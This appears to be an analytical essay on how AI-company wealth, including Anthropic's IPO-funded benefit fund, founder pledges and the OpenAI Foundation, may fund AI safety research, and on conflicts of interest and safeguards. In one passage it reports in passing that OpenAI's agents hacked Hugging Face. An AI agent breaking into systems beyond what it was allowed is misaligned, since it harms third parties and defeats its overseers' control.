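The value of the stake is the most certain figure here. The fund's shares were worth $70.3 billion at the offer price and $75.3 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The first value is slightly less than $75 billion because Anthropic calculated the 5% before it issued new shares for the listing.

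The other two assumptions are guesses, and the fraction going to AI safety matters most. If it fell from a tenth to a hundredth, researchers would lose far more money than if the share price halved.

The 5% spending rate comes from American tax law, which requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year or face a penalty tax. Congress imposed this rule because donors get tax relief when they give to foundations, and could otherwise leave the money invested forever. The rule does not apply to an ordinary company such as Anthropic's fund, so the board could legally spend nothing for ten years or spend everything in one year.

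The OpenAI Foundation appears to be exempt from the minimum too, because OpenAI's non-profit has previously filed its tax returns as a public charity, and the rule does not cover public charities. Five per cent of a $130 billion stake would be $6.5 billion a year, nearly 160 times what the Foundation gave in 2025.

A fund that keeps all its wealth in one company's shares also has to sell more of them to maintain its spending when the price falls. If the price halved, Anthropic's fund would have to sell 10% of its shares each year instead of 5% to keep spending $3.75 billion a year, and it would have fewer left if the price recovered. It could avoid this by selling some shares while the price is high and investing the proceeds elsewhere, as a sovereign wealth fund does with oil revenue.

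### Promises by founders and employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. One per cent of that sum would be $1.12 billion, more than Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts with its own shares. The match for early employees was three to one, so a gift worth $1 million gave charity $4 million. About half the staff take part. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the company says the fund, the founders' pledges and the matching scheme together cover roughly 20% of its shares. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown, but subtracting the fund and the founders' $112 billion leaves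 about $100 billion for the employees' gifts and the match.

The matching scheme is further along than the fund. Token Runner found that Anthropic recorded $541 million in expenses for the scheme in 2025, almost as much as the $566 million that Manifund's funders gave to AI safety that year. But the $541 million is an accounting cost for shares going to all kinds of causes, not just AI safety, and some of those shares may still be in donors' accounts.

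Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity that holds the money until the donor recommends a grant. The donor gets the tax relief immediately and cannot take the money back. American law sets no deadline for granting it, so an employee could donate shares in 2027 and not choose a laboratory to fund until 2035.

Most of the staff have to wait until spring 2027 to sell or donate the bulk of their shares after the listing, so AI safety organisations that are hiring now cannot count on this money for next year's salaries. Founders also do not always keep such promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones, because many of them think the technology is both very promising and very dangerous.

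Some of the money will certainly go to causes other than AI safety. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for it, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will soon donate to a government savings scheme for children.

### Forty billion dollars a year

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. Berger said the projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and Anthropic has since done so. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had made a similar rough estimate in May, at least $37 billion a year, based on the leading companies' valuations.

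These projections require more than the known commitments. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, Anthropic's fund, the founders' pledge and the employees' gifts total roughly $417 billion. Spending 5% of that a year would provide about $21 billion, about half of Berger's figure. The rest would have to come from faster spending, higher share prices, or other people who have made money from AI, such as investors and OpenAI's staff. All of these are possible, but $40 billion is more hopeful than cautious.

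AI safety would need only a small part of this money. One per cent of $40 billion a year is $400 million. Five per cent is $2 billion, slightly more than the total in Manifund's table for 2026. A field of perhaps 3,000 people would struggle at first to spend $2 billion a year well.

### Research that depends on AI share prices

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that research budgets rise and fall with the price of AI shares. She gives the example of Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to help investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Redwood depends on a large grant from Coefficient, whose next wave of donors will probably have made their money from companies like the ones Redwood investigates.

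This is a serious weakness, because the budget could shrink when researchers are needed most. A bad accident would probably lower AI companies' share prices, leaving donors with less to give just as governments and the public wanted more research into what had gone wrong. The companies might also be cutting their own safety teams at the same time. FTX's grantees were similarly dependent on one industry, and some lost promised funding when the crypto exchange collapsed in 2022.

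How much a fall in share prices affects a grant, however, depends on when the donor sells the shares and pays the money. If a donor sells $100 million of shares and pays a laboratory the whole amount at once, a later crash cannot reduce the grant, as long as the laboratory keeps the money somewhere safe. If the donor instead promises $20 million a year for five years and keeps the shares, a crash in the second year could wipe out most of the grant. For researchers offered money from AI fortunes, the timing of the payments therefore matters nearly as much as the amount.

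Share prices could affect donors' judgement as well as their budgets. Someone with $50 million in Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer research that helps Anthropic sell reliable products over research that supports a legal limit on training larger models. Most donors would sincerely deny that this influenced them, and some have chosen to give away a fortune because they worry about AI. But a small bias across hundreds of donors could still leave one kind of research short of money.

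### Whether the donors are new

Anthropic's leaders were interested in effective charity long before they were rich. Pollard writes that when Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about his donations. Olson describes the founders and some employees as having close ties to effective altruism.

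Much of the new money may therefore go through existing organisations. Pollard says Coefficient is best placed to direct it, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. If thousands of employees rely on Coefficient's advisers, the field will gain many donors but few new people deciding where the money goes.

Anthropic's staff could still bring in some new opinions. The company has about 5,300 employees, so if half participate, there would be about 2,650 possible donors. Many of them understand AI models better than any professional grantmaker does. A researcher who has spent two years studying a model's internal activity may know which outside group has the best ideas, and could send it $200,000 without asking a committee. Even if only 50 employees gave substantial sums and made their own choices, they would roughly double the number of people who select AI safety grants, which the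 lower estimate puts at 30 to 60 worldwide.

Berger does not expect Coefficient to dominate. He said in July that there was "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches". He seems sincere, but other organisations will need experienced staff, who are scarce. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that matches donors with scientific projects, warned Pollard that spending charitable money well is difficult.

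The OpenAI Foundation is a clearer addition to the field because it has its own wealth, its own board and a programme led by someone from OpenAI. But its money is also the hardest for outside evaluators to accept, and METR already refuses it. Anthropic's fund would create the same conflict of interest for anyone who tests Anthropic's models, although it is less obvious whether a gift from a single Anthropic employee should count as one.

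Ties to effective altruism are also a political liability. The Trump White House has attacked the movement, and a former official, Taylor Budowich, used Amodei's old GiveWell post to mock how Anthropic's leaders think about charity. A policy group that wants Republicans to listen to it might prefer to take no Anthropic money.

### The Frontier Model Forum's $10 million fund

AI companies have tried a joint fund for independent safety research once before. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund, which kept the companies at some distance from the grants.

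That arrangement lasted less than two years. The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the fund. The fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and named its latest grantees in December 2025. According to Manifund, the Forum will use what remains for narrow projects on urgent problems.

The fund spent its money as intended, but the companies have not refilled it, even though they are far richer than they were in 2023. Ten million dollars would have paid for about six hours of Anthropic's computing in the spring of 2026. A laboratory that hoped for lasting support from the fund was disappointed, but the companies had never committed to a second round.

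Smaller firms have begun to offer similar funding. Mercor, which supplies human experts to help train AI models, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. Researchers in the US and the UK can apply at any time, and the research topics include models that recognise tests or escape from them. Mercor sells its services to AI companies, so an evaluator would need to consider that connection too.

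### How sponsors affect results

The best evidence on how company money affects research comes from medicine, because drug companies have paid for thousands of trials that reviewers can compare with independent ones. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers that made such comparisons. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At that second ratio, if half of independent studies favoured a drug, about two thirds of sponsored ones would.

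The usual checks for badly run trials did not explain the difference. A sponsor can get a better result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by measuring the outcomes where the drug does best. It can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

AI companies could influence safety research in the same ways. A company that paid for an evaluation might suggest tests that its models usually pass, or give researchers access to an older model with fewer problems. Readers would then get too favourable an impression, even if every number in the paper were correct.

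The medical figures probably overstate the danger for many AI grants. Drug companies often design and run trials of their own products, whereas a foundation that gives a professor an unrestricted grant has much less control. A company's money is unlikely to change the proof of a theorem, but it could greatly affect tests of the donor's own models or advice on how strictly governments should regulate them.

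There are better figures on how common company funding is in AI research than on its effects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received support from large technology companies. This does not prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, but it means that "independent" academics are often less independent than they look, and that a university affiliation does not show who funds a researcher.

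### Safeguards

A donor can reduce a conflict of interest by giving up the shares that cause it. Coefficient, for example, donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, although their eventual value is uncertain.

Moskovitz and Tuna took a different approach with their own Anthropic shares, which a spokesperson said they moved into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The spokesperson did not name the non-profit. If it supports causes that the couple care about, they still have some reason to want the shares to rise. They could remove most of the doubt by naming it and saying who controls it.

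The OpenAI Foundation cannot easily follow Coefficient's rule, because its stake in OpenAI is also its source of funds. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $1.3 billion, ten times the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June. It could instead give a fixed sum to an independent body and have no say in how that body spends it. The UK's Alignment Project is close to this model, though it still lets funders score applications.

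Anthropic has a similar option, because under its registration document the board may transfer the fund's shares to a third party. The board could give a tenth of them to a charity that has its own trustees, must sell the shares within a few years and must pay out a minimum amount each year. That charity would start with about $7.5 billion, and Anthropic could not take the money back after an embarrassing report. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, so outsiders can ask for this arrangement before the board settles the rules.

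Grantees can also protect themselves by insisting on the right to publish without a funder's approval, asking for several years' money in advance and limiting how much they take from any one company's shareholders. Evaluators can refuse such money altogether and apply to funders like Astralis, which does not accept donations from major AI companies or their employees.

Company money can help even the groups that refuse it. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for $50 million of mathematical theory, training and computing, Coefficient could spend $50 million more on evaluators and policy groups. This would work only if the Foundation chose projects that Coefficient already planned to fund and Coefficient spent the savings on AI safety.
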